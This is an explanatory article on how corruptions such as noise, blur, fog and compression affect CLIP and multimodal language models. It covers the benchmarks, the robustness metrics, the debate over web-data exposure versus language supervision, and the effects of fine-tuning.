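# Robustness of vision-language and multimodal models to corrupted images

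## Image corruptions, multimodal models and how robustness is measured

Vision-language models link images with text. Some match a picture to one of several written labels. Others, the multimodal language models behind current chatbots, write answers to questions about a picture. Developers mostly test both kinds on sharp, well-lit images. In real use, poor lenses, bad light, lossy compression and careless resizing often degrade the images, which can reduce accuracy. Researchers who study robustness measure this drop in accuracy and try to explain it.

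In an example from *R-Bench* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark of everyday image damage, a model answers the question "How many signs are in this image?" by choosing one, two or three. It correctly chooses three for the clean photograph but two for a degraded copy. One such pair proves little, because a model that samples its words at random can change its answer even on an identical image. Benchmarks therefore compare scores over hundreds or thousands of pairs.

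### Corruptions, natural shifts and attacks

A corruption is a change to an image that no attacker has optimised and that leaves the correct answer the same. Its severity is the strength setting, usually one of three or five steps. The scheme that most later work borrows from comes from Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*. They took the validation photographs of ImageNet, a large collection labelled with 1,000 object classes, and made damaged copies of them with 15 types of corruption at five severities each, which gives 75 test conditions. The result is ImageNet-C. Its types fall into four families:

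- **Noise:** Gaussian noise, as in low light; shot noise, which comes from the discrete nature of light; and impulse noise, which bit errors can cause.
- **Blur:** defocus, frosted glass, camera motion, and the zoom blur of a camera moving quickly towards an object.
- **Weather:** snow, frost on the lens, fog, and changes of brightness.
- **Digital:** changes of contrast, elastic stretching of small regions, pixelation, and JPEG compression.

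Hendrycks and Dietterich randomised the corruptions where they could, so the fog, for example, differs from image to image. They saved the files as lightly compressed JPEGs, so even the "noise" images are slightly compressed. They also discouraged training on the test corruptions, because earlier work had found that a network tuned on one kind of blur does not necessarily perform well on another.

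Later benchmarks added a geometric family of corruptions. *VLM-RobustBench* (Saxena, Suglia and Minervini, 2026) includes rotation, shear and changes of perspective, and moves elastic stretching into this family from the digital one. It also tests mirror flips and inverted colours, which fit the definition of a corruption less well, since a horizontal flip changes the right answer to "is the dog on the left?". The most severe corruptions also fit it less well. Li and colleagues set their strongest level at the point where the damage can mislead people too, so a model's error there may only mean that the image no longer shows what is needed to answer.

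Severity levels are not directly comparable across studies, because Saxena and colleagues recalibrated the settings they took from ImageNet-C and other groups choose their own. A higher level also does not reliably mean more harm. Averaged over nine models, the mildest glass blur in VLM-RobustBench lowered accuracy on one question set by 8.1 percentage points, while the strongest darkening lowered it by 1.6. Accuracy can even be higher at a higher severity of the same corruption. In *Beyond Feature Fidelity* (2026), an unadapted model answered 56.8% of questions about overexposed photographs correctly at the lowest severity and 60.5% at the highest. Differences of a few points may be sampling noise, but they are a reason to distrust any claim based on a single severity step.

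In *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) define natural shifts as those that come from how people collected the test images, without later editing, such as a new collection gathered by ImageNet's original method or images of household objects in unusual settings. They call edited test sets, including corrupted images, synthetic shifts. Across 204 ImageNet classifiers, they found that robustness to synthetic shifts often carried over little or not at all to natural ones. A good score on blur and noise is therefore weak evidence of robustness to sketches or new photographs, and vice versa.

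An adversarial change is one that somebody has fitted to the model in order to make it fail. Hendrycks and Dietterich put the difference in two formulas. For a classifier f, an image x with correct label y, and a set of corruptions C:

corruption robustness = average over c in C of P( f(c(x)) = y )

adversarial robustness = minimum over δ with ‖δ‖ < b of P( f(x + δ) = y )

Corruption robustness is a model's average performance on images damaged without regard to the model, ideally weighted by how often each kind of damage occurs. Adversarial robustness is its worst-case performance over every small pattern δ that an attacker could add within a budget b. Some attacks fall between the two. For example, Wang, Jia and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking Zero-Shot Robustness of Multimodal Foundation Models*, count writing a wrong class name across a photograph as an attack, which requires malice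 but no optimisation of pixels. Papers also use the terms inconsistently, so a reader has to check what the experimenters did to the images. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Robust-U1*, use "adversarial corruptions" for ordinary synthetic degradations that no attacker has tuned.

### How CLIP classifies an image

*Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim et al., 2021) introduced CLIP, an OpenAI model that consists of an image encoder and a text encoder. Each encoder turns its input into a vector, a list of numbers. OpenAI trained both encoders together on 400 million images paired with text from the internet. In a batch of N image-text pairs, training raises the cosine similarity (closeness in direction) between the vectors of the N matching pairs and lowers it for the N² − N mismatched pairs.

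To classify a picture without further training, which researchers call zero-shot use, one writes a sentence for every class, typically "A photo of a {label}.", and encodes each sentence as a vector t. The image encoder produces a vector v. The probability of class k is then

p(k) = exp( cos(v, t_k) / τ ) / Σ_j exp( cos(v, t_j) / τ )

where τ is a learned constant that sets how sharply the model favours the closest match. The class with the highest probability is the answer.

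A corruption can do harm at three points. First, software scales the picture to a fixed square, 336 pixels a side in the version that Radford and colleagues found best. Shrinking a large photograph averages away some fine noise, but it can also erase small details that blur had left barely visible. Next, the encoder computes v from the damaged pixels. Random cropping was the only deliberate image variation in CLIP's training, so the training images included noise or fog only if the original web pictures did. Finally, the model compares v with the text vectors. The corruption doesn't change the text vectors, since the text encoder never receives the image, so the answer changes only if v ends up closer to a wrong class than to the right one. It takes a smaller change in v to confuse two similar breeds of dog than to confuse a dog with a lorry, which is one reason the same damage can greatly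 reduce accuracy on a fine-grained test and barely affect it on a coarse one.

### How a multimodal language model answers a question

A multimodal language model has more stages, and most designs run through them in this order.

1. **Resizing.** Software scales the image to the size that the encoder expects, or cuts a large image into tiles and handles them separately. Small print can vanish here before any learned component is involved.
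2. **Patches.** The encoder divides the image into small squares, often 14 or 16 pixels wide. Blur mixes neighbouring patches, while a warp or a clumsy resampling moves edges across their borders.
3. **Encoding.** A vision encoder, often CLIP-style, turns the patches into feature vectors. Damage can push these away from anything the encoder produced in training.
4. **Projection.** A projector, a learned layer that some papers call the readout or interface, converts the features into tokens, the units that the language model processes. If it learned its conversion on clean features, it can misread shifted ones that still contain the answer.
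5. **Answering.** The language model takes the image tokens together with the question and writes a reply. When the visual evidence is thin, it can fall back on its language prior, that is, on what it can guess from the question and its training.

Experiments in *CLEAR* (Hao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) give some evidence of where the loss occurs. They used Bagel, an open model that can both interpret and generate images. Under heavy corruption, Bagel averaged 59.57 over six benchmarks. Further training in text-only reasoning left the average at 59.56, while training the model to generate a repaired internal version of the image before answering raised it to 64.97. The lack of improvement from text-only training suggests that the loss did not come from poor reasoning about adequate visual evidence. It is unclear whether the gain from generation came from recovering detail still in the pixels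 or from adding plausible detail that was not there.

*Beyond Feature Fidelity* separates the third stage from the fourth. Recovering the damaged features without adapting the interface gave mixed results. At the strongest Gaussian blur, it lowered accuracy from 55.3% to 54.6%, while adapting the interface as well raised accuracy to 56.5%. These differences are small, but they fit the idea that good features are of limited use to a component that has not learned to use them.

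Because of the fifth stage, a benchmark shows the damage only where its questions need the image. *Demystifying the Visual Quality Paradox in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025) reports results for LLaVA-1.5, a widely studied open model with 7 billion parameters. Defocus blur lowered its score on TextVQA, where the model must read words in photographs, from 58.2 to 54.1. On MMMU, a set of college-level exam questions, the same blur raised its score from 28.7 to 29.5. This rise is weak evidence that blur helps, because at 28.7 the model had little skill to lose and may have answered many of the questions without much use of the picture. Saxena and colleagues correct for this by also testing with the image removed. They subtract the no-image accuracy from the clean accuracy to get the visual gain, then divide the drop in accuracy under corruption by that gain to get a relative corruption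 error.

### Accuracy, drop and retention

Clean accuracy is the share of correct answers on the undamaged images, and corrupted accuracy is the share on the damaged copies. Two simple measures compare them:

drop = clean accuracy − corrupted accuracy, in percentage points

retention = corrupted accuracy / clean accuracy

Accuracy on corrupted images and the drop from clean accuracy can rank models in opposite ways. Suppose a hypothetical model A answers 90% of questions correctly on clean images and 72% on noisy ones, while model B goes from 75% to 68%. Model A is 4 points more accurate on the noisy images, but it loses 18 points from its clean accuracy while B loses only 7. Tang and colleagues' tests include a real case of this, at the strongest corruption on MMMB, a multilingual multiple-choice benchmark.

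| Model | Clean (%) | Corrupted (%) | Drop (points) | Retention (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented model A | 90.0 | 72.0 | 18.0 | 80.0 |
| Invented model B | 75.0 | 68.0 | 7.0 | 90.7 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B on MMMB | 80.60 | 74.50 | 6.10 | 92.4 |
| Gemma3-4B on MMMB | 71.01 | 69.14 | 1.87 | 97.4 |

Someone choosing a model for a foggy harbour camera should pick the one with the higher accuracy on corrupted images, which is A, or Qwen if the choice is between the two real models. To estimate how much accuracy is lost to fog, and whether a better lens would be worth buying, they need the drop in accuracy from clean to corrupted images.

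Retention can also be misleading because it counts correct guesses. On four-option questions, a model that scores 30% on clean images and 28% on corrupted ones retains 93% of its accuracy, but its margin over random guessing (25%) has shrunk from 5 points to 3. *ChEF* (2023), an evaluation framework for multimodal models, therefore scores the relative change in accuracy beyond random guessing.

For each corruption, Hendrycks and Dietterich add up a classifier's error rates over the five severities and divide by the same sum for AlexNet, a network from 2012, so that hard corruptions don't dominate the average. The mean over the 15 corruption types fell from 100 for AlexNet to 76.7 for the newer ResNet-50. But ResNet-50 also had a lower error rate on clean images, 23.9% against 43.5%. When they subtracted each network's clean error first, to measure only how much corruption increased its errors,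 ResNet-50 was no more robust than AlexNet and, if anything, less so.

### Effective and relative robustness

Taori and colleagues treat this as a problem of confounding: a better classifier does better nearly everywhere, so its score on shifted images mostly reflects its general skill. They define effective robustness as

ρ(f) = acc₂(f) − β( acc₁(f) )

where acc₁ is accuracy on the standard test set, acc₂ is accuracy on the shifted one, and β gives the acc₂ that one would expect from a model with that acc₁. To get β, they plot models that have had no special robustness treatment, rescale both accuracies with the logit function log(p / (1 − p)), and fit a straight line. A model on the line has ρ = 0. If such a line gave the invented models A and B expected accuracies of 70% and 55%, their effective robustness would be +2 and +13 points. More training data of the same kind normally moves a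 model along the line and not above it, as *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (2022) points out.

Their second measure, relative robustness, is for judging a remedy:

τ(f′) = acc₂(f′) − acc₂(f)

Here f′ is the treated model and f is the same model untreated. A remedy should score above zero on both measures, because either one alone can make it look better than it is. On one test of small changes between video frames, classifiers hardened against attacks had an average effective robustness of +6.7 points, but the ResNet-50 models among them had an average relative robustness of −8.5. The hardened classifiers were above the trend line mainly because the treatment had lowered their ordinary accuracy so much.

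Relative robustness also equals the gain in clean accuracy plus the reduction in the accuracy drop caused by corruption. *Latent Denoising Improves Visual Alignment in Large Multimodal Models* (2026) reports that its training method raised a LLaVA model's accuracy from 57.4% to 60.4% under severe noise and from 61.9% to 63.5% on clean images. Of the 3.0 points gained under noise, 1.6 would have come from general improvement and 1.4 from a smaller drop.

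Measuring effective robustness requires fitting a line to a large family of comparable models, which ImageNet classifiers provide. Studies of multimodal language models usually test a dozen or so systems with different training data, and tend to report plain accuracies and drops. The names of their metrics can mislead. *R-Bench* calculates "relative robustness" by multiplying the score of the clean answer by the agreement between the clean and corrupted answers. *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026) measures "average drop" from severity 1 to severity 5, leaving out the clean image. A hypothetical model that scores 80 on clean images, 60 at severity 1 and 54 at severity 5 would therefore have an average drop of 10%, although it lost about a third of its clean score.

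### What each kind of study can answer

Zero-shot classification tests of CLIP come closest to isolating the image encoder, since no language model can compensate for its errors. Testing such an encoder before and after fine-tuning shows whether specialising it makes it less robust. Question-answering benchmarks with corrupted images measure what a user would notice, but their scores don't separate perception from guesswork. Controlled experiments on resolution and tiling change one preprocessing step at a time, and reading tests on scans and screenshots cover the task where a few lost pixels matter most. Researchers swap or repair single components to locate a failure inside a model.

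Other tests examine a model's behaviour as well as its accuracy. Some use blank or missing images to check whether the model makes up details it could not have seen, while others check whether it notices and reports a poor-quality image. In video tests, the model may be able to use a neighbouring frame to fill in what a damaged one lacks. In robot trials, an error becomes a movement, which affects later camera images. Researchers also test which of these losses can be reversed by training or by processing at the time of use, and how much these remedies reduce performance on clean images. Most published tests use open models of modest size, well behind the strongest systems of late 2026, so their results apply only to the named models at the date of the test.

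## Zero-shot classification tests of CLIP on corrupted images

In 2021 Radford and colleagues reported that zero-shot CLIP closed up to 75% of the robustness gap, the difference between a classifier's accuracy on ImageNet and its accuracy on test sets with a natural shift. They used seven such sets, including sketches, artistic renditions and video frames. For example, a ResNet-101, an ordinary convolutional network trained on ImageNet's labels, scores 76.2% on ImageNet but only 25.2% on sketches of the same classes. Closing 75% of this 51-point gap would reduce it to about 13 points. None of the seven sets tests corruptions, so the result does not show whether CLIP is also more robust to noise, blur or compression.

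### CLIP against ImageNet classifiers

Wang and colleagues tested CLIP's zero-shot classification with RoZ, a benchmark of seven natural shifts, three synthetic ones and a range of attacks. They ran six CLIP models from OpenAI's original release. Four of these, two ResNets and two Vision Transformers (ViTs), have a counterpart with the same architecture trained on ImageNet's labels. ViTs treat an image as a grid of patches, and ViT-B/32 and ViT-B/16 are base-sized models with patches 32 and 16 pixels wide. Comparing counterparts keeps the architecture fixed but changes the training images, the training objective and access to ImageNet's labels all at once.

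The CLIP models did well on natural shifts relative to their clean accuracy. CLIP's ViT-B/16 scored 66.9% on ImageNet, 17 points below its counterpart's 84.2%, but it scored higher on artistic renditions (77.8% vs. 50.9%) and sketches (48.5% vs. 38.1%). CLIP's ViT-B/32 was less accurate than its counterpart on five of the seven sets in Wang and colleagues' table, by less than 4 points on four of them. This contradicts their statement that CLIP beat its counterparts on every natural shift except newly collected ImageNet-style photographs.

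On ImageNet-C the ImageNet classifiers came out ahead. The accuracies below are averages over all 15 corruptions and five severities.

| Architecture | Training | Clean (%) | ImageNet-C (%) | Drop (points) | Retention (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet labels | 76.13 | 39.17 | 36.96 | 51.5 |
| ResNet-50 | CLIP | 59.85 | 26.67 | 33.18 | 44.6 |
| ResNet-101 | ImageNet labels | 77.37 | 44.10 | 33.27 | 57.0 |
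| ResNet-101 | CLIP | 62.32 | 32.07 | 30.25 | 51.5 |
| ViT-B/32 | ImageNet labels | 78.73 | 50.79 | 27.94 | 64.5 |
| ViT-B/32 | CLIP | 63.40 | 40.31 | 23.09 | 63.6 |
| ViT-B/16 | ImageNet labels | 84.20 | 60.12 | 24.08 | 71.4 |
| ViT-B/16 | CLIP | 68.43 | 43.87 | 24.56 | 64.1 |

The supervised ImageNet classifier is more accurate than zero-shot CLIP in 59 of the 60 combinations of four architectures and 15 corruptions. The exception is ViT-B/32 on snow. The supervised model is therefore the better choice for sorting corrupted photographs into ImageNet's 1,000 classes.

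Wang and colleagues conclude that CLIP is markedly less robust, but most of its accuracy deficit is already present on clean images. On ImageNet-C, CLIP's ViT-B/16 is 16.3 points less accurate than its counterpart. The gap on clean images is 15.8 points, so CLIP's larger drop under corruption adds only 0.5. Even this small difference is uncertain, because the paper gives CLIP's ViT-B/16 a clean accuracy of 68.4% in one table and 66.9% in another, and using the lower figure makes CLIP's drop smaller than its counterpart's. For the other three architectures, corruption lowers CLIP's accuracy by 3 to 5 points less than its counterpart's.

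The ImageNet classifiers retain a larger share of their clean accuracy in all four pairs, but CLIP loses fewer points in three. Because the clean accuracies are so far apart, effective robustness is the better measure. CLIP's ViT-B/32 has a clean accuracy almost 13 points below that of the supervised ResNet-50 but scores a point higher on ImageNet-C, so it does better than a trend line through that ResNet would predict. The supervised ViT-B/32 also does much better than the ResNet, however, which suggests that much of the advantage comes from the architecture. Wang and colleagues describe the effective robustness of CLIP and the standard models as comparable outside the natural shifts. CLIP therefore does about as well on corruptions as its clean accuracy implies, but considerably better than that on natural shifts.

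The results on ImageNet-P are harder to explain by clean accuracy. This test set contains sequences in which a picture changes slightly from frame to frame, for example through a gradual rotation. The flip rate measures how often a model's top answer changes between frames, whether or not it is right, on a scale where AlexNet scores 100. CLIP's ViT-B/16 had a flip rate of 64.9 against 33.2 for its counterpart, and the ResNet-50 pair had rates of 113.7 and 57.9. In all four pairs, CLIP's answers changed about twice as often. A model that scores two classes almost equally switches between them more easily, so lower accuracy may still contribute, but these figures are better evidence of instability in CLIP than its ImageNet-C scores.

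### Accuracy at each severity

Averages over five severities don't show how far accuracy falls at the highest one. *BATCLIP* (Maharana, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) measured zero-shot CLIP's accuracy at every severity on corrupted versions of ImageNet and of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two sets of tiny photographs with 10 and 100 classes. Accuracy already fell noticeably at severity 1 for most corruptions. At severity 5, the ViT-B/16 model scored as follows.

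| Test set | Classes | Clean (%) | Mean of 15 corruptions (%) | Retention (%) | Gaussian noise (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 90.1 | 61.16 | 67.9 | 37.92 |
| CIFAR-100 | 100 | 66.6 | 35.79 | 53.7 | 19.64 |
| ImageNet | 1,000 | 67.7 | 24.51 | 36.2 | 11.18 |

The same encoder keeps two thirds of its accuracy with 10 classes and about one third with 1,000. When there are more classes, or more similar ones, a smaller shift in the image vector is enough to change the answer. However, the number of classes is not the only difference between the tests. CIFAR images are only 32 pixels wide and have to be enlarged for the encoder, so "severity 5" does not mean the same amount of damage in each dataset.

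On ImageNet the type of corruption matters as much as its strength. At severity 5, accuracy was 54.2% for changed brightness, 35.9% for fog and 33.3% for JPEG compression, but 17.2% for reduced contrast, 12.7% for elastic stretching and 11% to 13% for the three kinds of noise. The mean at severity 5 was 24.5%, far below the 43.9% that RoZ reports for the same architecture over all severities. Together, the two figures imply an average of about 49% at severities 1 to 4. This estimate is rough because Wang and colleagues averaged 80 prompts per class, while Maharana and colleagues used one prompt and 5,000 images per corruption.

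Kim, Hwang and Cho (2026) report accuracy at each ImageNet-C severity level in *Bridging CLIP with DINO*, though for a CLIP model that they adapted to the test images with the help of a second encoder. Its mean accuracy fell from 60.1% at severity 1 to 55.2%, 51.5%, 44.8% and 36.9% at severities 2 to 5, with the largest drops in the last two steps. Under elastic stretching, however, accuracy rose from 44.6% at severity 2 to 57.1% at severity 3.

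The severity at which CLIP's accuracy noticeably falls also depends on the test. In *SwordBench* (2026), a benchmark for methods that edit image representations, Gaussian noise visibly lowers accuracy only at severity 3 and above, and shot noise only at severity 4 and above. The benchmark's experiments leave out severity 5 because it alters the images too drastically. Many papers on adapting CLIP report results only at severity 5, so their baseline figures are a poor guide to CLIP's accuracy on slightly grainy photographs.

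### What happens to the image vectors

*Uniformity First* (Adachi, Yamaguchi and Hamagami, 2025) studies how corruption changes the vectors that CLIP compares. It uses a ViT-B/16 from OpenCLIP, an open reimplementation of CLIP. The model was trained on LAION, a public collection of captioned web images. It scored 67.0% on clean ImageNet and averaged 23.1% on ImageNet-C, close to the original CLIP at severity 5.

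Uniformity loss measures how evenly CLIP's image vectors spread over the sphere on which they all lie. An even spread keeps different images apart, and the loss rises as the vectors bunch together. It was 0.51 on clean ImageNet and 0.54 on a natural distribution shift that cut accuracy to 32.9%, but it averaged 0.72 on corrupted images and reached about 0.85 under noise. So CLIP can fail on difficult natural photographs while its vectors remain well separated, but under corruption the vectors themselves carry less information about what is in the image.

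This would explain why better prompts help so little, since a prompt can change only the text vectors and the image vectors are the ones that have lost their separation. Adachi and colleagues named the corruption in the prompt, using the form "a photo of a [class name] corrupted by [corruption name]" and ten synonyms for each corruption. Average accuracy fell from 23.1% to 22.7%. An ensemble of 80 general prompts raised it to 24.0%. Wang and colleagues used an algorithm to search for better prompt words and gained 0.3 points on ImageNet-C with ViT-B/16. Maharana and colleagues saw no large change with prompts chosen to suit the corruption.

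### Larger and newer encoders

Larger CLIP encoders classify corrupted images more accurately. At severity 5 on ImageNet-C, Maharana and colleagues measured 39.6% accuracy for ViT-L/14, a large Vision Transformer, against 24.5% for ViT-B/16 and 23.2% for ViT-B/32. Some of this gain will reflect higher clean accuracy. However, size and clean accuracy don't fully determine accuracy on corrupted images. In RoZ, the largest CLIP ResNet was more accurate than CLIP's ViT-B/16 on clean images (70.7% against 68.4%) but less accurate on ImageNet-C (41.4% against 43.9%).

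Vision Transformers do not keep this advantage under 3D corruptions, which take the geometry of the scene into account, so that a simulated lens can blur distant objects and leave near ones sharp. In *Toward a Holistic Evaluation of Robustness in CLIP Models*, Tu, Deng and Gedeon (2024) found that convolutional CLIP models were more stable than transformers under these corruptions. They also compared newer training recipes and found that none was best at everything. SigLIP, which judges each image-text pair separately rather than against the rest of the batch, improved robustness, but its confidence matched its accuracy poorly. ViTamin, a more recent encoder design, held up better under 3D corruptions.

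In their main experiment, Tu and colleagues compared how 84 zero-shot CLIP models and 127 ImageNet models with no image-text training handle natural variation within ImageNet. Labels on the test photographs described what was unusual about each one, such as an odd pose or a small object. For each of ten such factors, the researchers fitted a trend between a model's overall accuracy and its accuracy on photographs with that factor, then looked for models that departed from it. CLIP models did better than the trend predicted on six factors: colour, shape, texture, unusually small objects, unusually large objects, and images that look unlike others of their class. They did worse than predicted on unusual poses and partly visible objects, and followed the trend on unusual backgrounds.

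These factors are not corruptions, but they matter in practice because a damaged camera image often shows an object that is also small or half hidden. CLIP's strength on unusual textures did not carry over to Stylized ImageNet, an artificial test set in which an algorithm repaints photographs in the textures of artworks. In RoZ, CLIP's ViT-B/16 scored 25.8% on that set and its supervised counterpart scored 36.4%, even though Tu and colleagues found that CLIP models tend to classify by shape more than by texture, which ought to help on such images.

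The source of the training images affected these results more than the number of images did. Models trained on LAION did better on unusual shapes than models trained on OpenAI's collection, but worse on poses and backgrounds. But models trained on 80 million, 400 million and 2 billion LAION images all followed the same trend.

### Does web data explain the results?

The source of the images matters, which may be because CLIP does better on the kinds of image it saw in training. Researchers have used this idea to explain both poor and good results. Wang and colleagues suspect that CLIP does badly on synthetic shifts because its training data lacked such images, and Maharana and colleagues similarly suggest that training did not prepare the image encoder for corruptions. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025), in *LAION-C*, argue that web collections contain many blurred, noisy and compressed pictures,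 so a good score on ImageNet-C may only show that a model was trained on similar images.

They support this in three ways. By searching LAION for the names of corruptions and related words, they easily found pictures that resemble ImageNet-C's noise, blur, weather and digital damage. They then built a new test set, LAION-C, from six distortions that they expected to be rare even on the web:

- **Mosaic** rebuilds the picture from small tiles, each of which is another picture of similar colour.
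- **Glitched** shifts horizontal strips and colour channels sideways.
- **Vertical Lines** redraws the picture as bent line segments.
- **Geometric Shapes** covers it with overlapping circles, squares and stars.
- **Stickers** pastes patches of other images over it.
- **Luminance Checkerboard** brightens and darkens alternate squares of a grid.

Most of the 58 vision models scored similarly on a 16-class version of ImageNet-C, but their scores on LAION-C varied widely and fell faster as the distortion grew. The Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which measures how far apart two image collections lie in an encoder's feature space, was about 70 between LAION and LAION-C and about 40 between LAION and ImageNet-C.

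The search results show that corrupted images exist in LAION, but not how common they are. The difference in difficulty is partly by design, because Li, Klein and colleagues tuned the strongest level of each distortion until either people or a ViT-B model did no better than chance. FID compares whole collections, so it also reflects any difference in subject matter. It supports the claim that LAION-C is less like web data than ImageNet-C is, but does not measure how much exposure contributed to any model's score.

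LAION-C tests web-trained encoders that were further trained on ImageNet's labels, so it isn't a zero-shot test of CLIP either. This further training raises the encoders' accuracy on clean images and may explain why Li, Klein and colleagues describe web-trained models as strong on ImageNet-C while Wang and colleagues find zero-shot CLIP weak.

Their human experiment gives some evidence that robustness does not come only from exposure to similar distortions in training. Nineteen people in a dark laboratory classified distorted pictures into 16 categories, with 2.5 seconds to look at each picture and 11,400 trials in total. The best model roughly matched the best person on Mosaic, Glitched and Vertical Lines, although people beat every model on the strongest Vertical Lines. On the other three distortions the best model was far ahead. If the benchmark's assumption is right and these distortions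 are absent from web data, the best models can generalise to distortions they were not trained on. They don't seem to do so in the way people do, since the overlap between human and model errors ranged from chance level to moderate.

In RoZ, CLIP lost more points to JPEG compression than its supervised counterpart did in all four pairs, for example 27.4 against 22.7 for ResNet-50, even though JPEG artefacts must be among the most common kinds of damage on the web and exposure should make CLIP good at ignoring them. CLIP lost fewer points to fog in all four pairs, for example 21.3 against 30.3 for ResNet-50. Having some noisy pictures in the training data evidently isn't enough to make a model robust to noise. The LAION-trained model that Adachi and colleagues tested scored only 6% to 8% on the three kinds of noise, while the original CLIP scored 11% to 13% at severity 5.

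Exposure to similar images during training is a better-supported explanation for CLIP's success on natural shifts. Wang and colleagues took YFCC100M, a photo collection that supplied part of CLIP's training data, and removed test images that closely resembled pictures in it. CLIP's accuracy then fell on the newly collected ImageNet-style photographs and rose on Stylized ImageNet. They infer that overlap with the training data had inflated the natural-shift scores. This evidence is only suggestive, because OpenAI never released the full training set and images that resemble many others may simply be easier to classify.

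### Does language supervision make CLIP fragile?

*Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* had already traced CLIP's advantage on natural shifts to its training images rather than its use of language. In *Data or Language Supervision*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) reached a similar result with a controlled experiment. They trained two ViT-B/16 encoders, one with CLIP and one with DINO, from scratch on the same 10 million images for 20 epochs. The CLIP model learned from the images' captions, while the DINO model used no text and learned by comparing altered views of the same image. They then tested each encoder by training a linear classifier on its features.

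| Test set | CLIP (%) | DINO (%) |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 65.8 | 66.4 |
| ImageNetV2 (newly collected photographs) | 53.0 | 53.5 |
| CIFAR-10 | 90.7 | 92.1 |
| CIFAR-10.1 (newly collected photographs) | 82.8 | 86.0 |
| Stanford Cars (models of car) | 74.7 | 54.1 |

Captions helped greatly in telling similar cars apart but gave no advantage on the two natural shifts. Both shifts are mild, however, and neither involves corrupted images.

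Kim and colleagues blame language supervision for CLIP's drop in accuracy on corrupted images. They argue that training with captions pulls image vectors towards directions that correspond to words and preserves less fine visual structure. When an image is corrupted, they say, the encoder places it near a wrong class name and the model gives that answer with high confidence. They call this modality bias. They also claim that DINO keeps more of the fine structure, citing earlier work that includes Liu and colleagues, who found that CLIP responds more to the type of object and to written text, and DINO more to colour and style. That finding could equally count against DINO, because an encoder that is sensitive to colour might be more easily disturbed by a corruption that changes colours.

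The claim about high confidence is also doubtful for zero-shot CLIP. Kim and colleagues show confident errors in a CLIP model after test-time adaptation designed to make its predictions more certain. Adachi and colleagues measured zero-shot predictions and found that their average entropy, a measure of uncertainty, rose from 0.75 on clean images to 2.40 on corrupted ones. Predictions on corrupted images were therefore less certain on average, though some individual errors may still be confident.

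Kim and colleagues do have a result of their own that fits their account. They combined CLIP with DINO v2, a later version of DINO. Since DINO has no text encoder, it cannot match images to class names without help, so they translated CLIP's text vectors into DINO's feature space. For a batch of B test images with CLIP vectors c_i and DINO vectors d_i, they computed

M = (1/B) Σ_i c_i d_iᵀ

t′_k = Mᵀ t_k / ‖Mᵀ t_k‖

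where t_k is CLIP's text vector for class k and t′_k is its counterpart for DINO. M records which CLIP features tend to occur together with which DINO features. The combined model averages the class scores from the two encoders. Adding DINO v2 in this way to two existing adaptation methods raised their accuracy on ImageNet-C from 25.2% to 28.7% and from 30.1% to 32.6%.

These gains do not show that language supervision caused the original loss. Averaging two different encoders often helps, whatever their training, and DINO v2 was also trained on different images from CLIP. When Kim and colleagues replaced DINO v2 with four other encoders trained without text, accuracy on corrupted CIFAR-10 images changed by at most one point. The comparison lacks a second encoder trained on captions. If such an encoder improved accuracy as much, the absence of language supervision would not explain the gains.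 The DINO branch also does not independently measure DINO's robustness to corruption, because the translated class vectors depend on CLIP's image vectors.

CLIP's link to language clearly seems to reduce its accuracy on one kind of altered image, photographs with misleading text printed on them. When Wang and colleagues printed a wrong class name at eight places on each ImageNet photograph, CLIP's ViT-B/16 scored 45.6% and its supervised counterpart 80.1%. They attribute this gap to CLIP having learned to respond to written words as well as objects. Because the printed names exploit that specific ability, the result is little evidence of how CLIP handles fog or noise.

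### Tests that would separate the two explanations

The most direct test of language supervision would be to evaluate Liu and colleagues' two encoders on ImageNet-C, since they share an architecture and training images. If the CLIP encoder lost clearly more accuracy than the DINO encoder, exposure to corrupted web pictures could not explain the difference, because both saw the same pictures. The difference might still come from how the training images were altered, as DINO's alterations commonly include blur and colour changes, whereas CLIP's training used only random cropping. A fair comparison would train both encoders with the same alterations and use a linear classifier for each, so that CLIP's text vectors do not affect the result.

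Testing exposure requires the opposite design, with the same objective but different training images. One could train two CLIP models on equally large sets of captioned images, one of which has been filtered to remove visibly noisy, blurred and heavily compressed images. If exposure is what matters, the model trained on the filtered set should do worse on those corruptions in ImageNet-C but about equally well on clean images and on LAION-C's distortions. If the two models scored alike on all these tests, exposure to damaged images would explain little of CLIP's performance.

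## Before-and-after tests of fine-tuned CLIP models

Developers often fine-tune CLIP, or train it further on labelled examples of one task, such as telling car models apart. A before-and-after test measures how this affects robustness. Experimenters score a pretrained model on several test sets, fine-tune it on one dataset, and score it again on the sets left out of the training. Since the architecture and starting weights stay the same, any change comes from the fine-tuning. The test can't by itself separate the effect of the new images from that of the training settings, which matter a great deal.

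### Why fine-tuning can reduce robustness

A simple linear model shows how fine-tuning can distort useful features. Let the encoder turn an image x into features Bx, and let a classification head w turn those features into a score wᵀBx. If y is the correct score and the loss is half the squared error, the gradient for the encoder is

∂L/∂B = (wᵀBx − y) w xᵀ

The update to the encoder B is proportional to the head's weights w, so if the head starts with random weights, the first updates change the encoder in arbitrary directions to compensate for the poor head. The update also changes features only for images that overlap with the training images x. The head adapts to these changed features, but an image unlike the training images still produces the old features, which the head may no longer fit.

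Kumar and colleagues made this argument in 2022 for LP-FT, a method that first trains the head alone on frozen features (linear probing) and then fine-tunes the whole network. The error term in the gradient is smaller by the time full fine-tuning starts, so the encoder's weights change less.

Fine-tuning can also reduce effective robustness while raising accuracy on both clean and shifted images. Suppose a model goes from 70% to 80% on clean images and from 60% to 62% on shifted ones. If the trend line for ordinary classifiers predicts 55% and then 67% on the shifted images, effective robustness has fallen from +5 to −5 points. *Interpreting CLIP* (Crabbé, Rodríguez and colleagues, 2023) tested five natural shifts but no corruptions. Fine-tuning zero-shot CLIP models on ImageNet lowered their effective robustness on these shifts, but for almost all pretraining sets a significant part remained.

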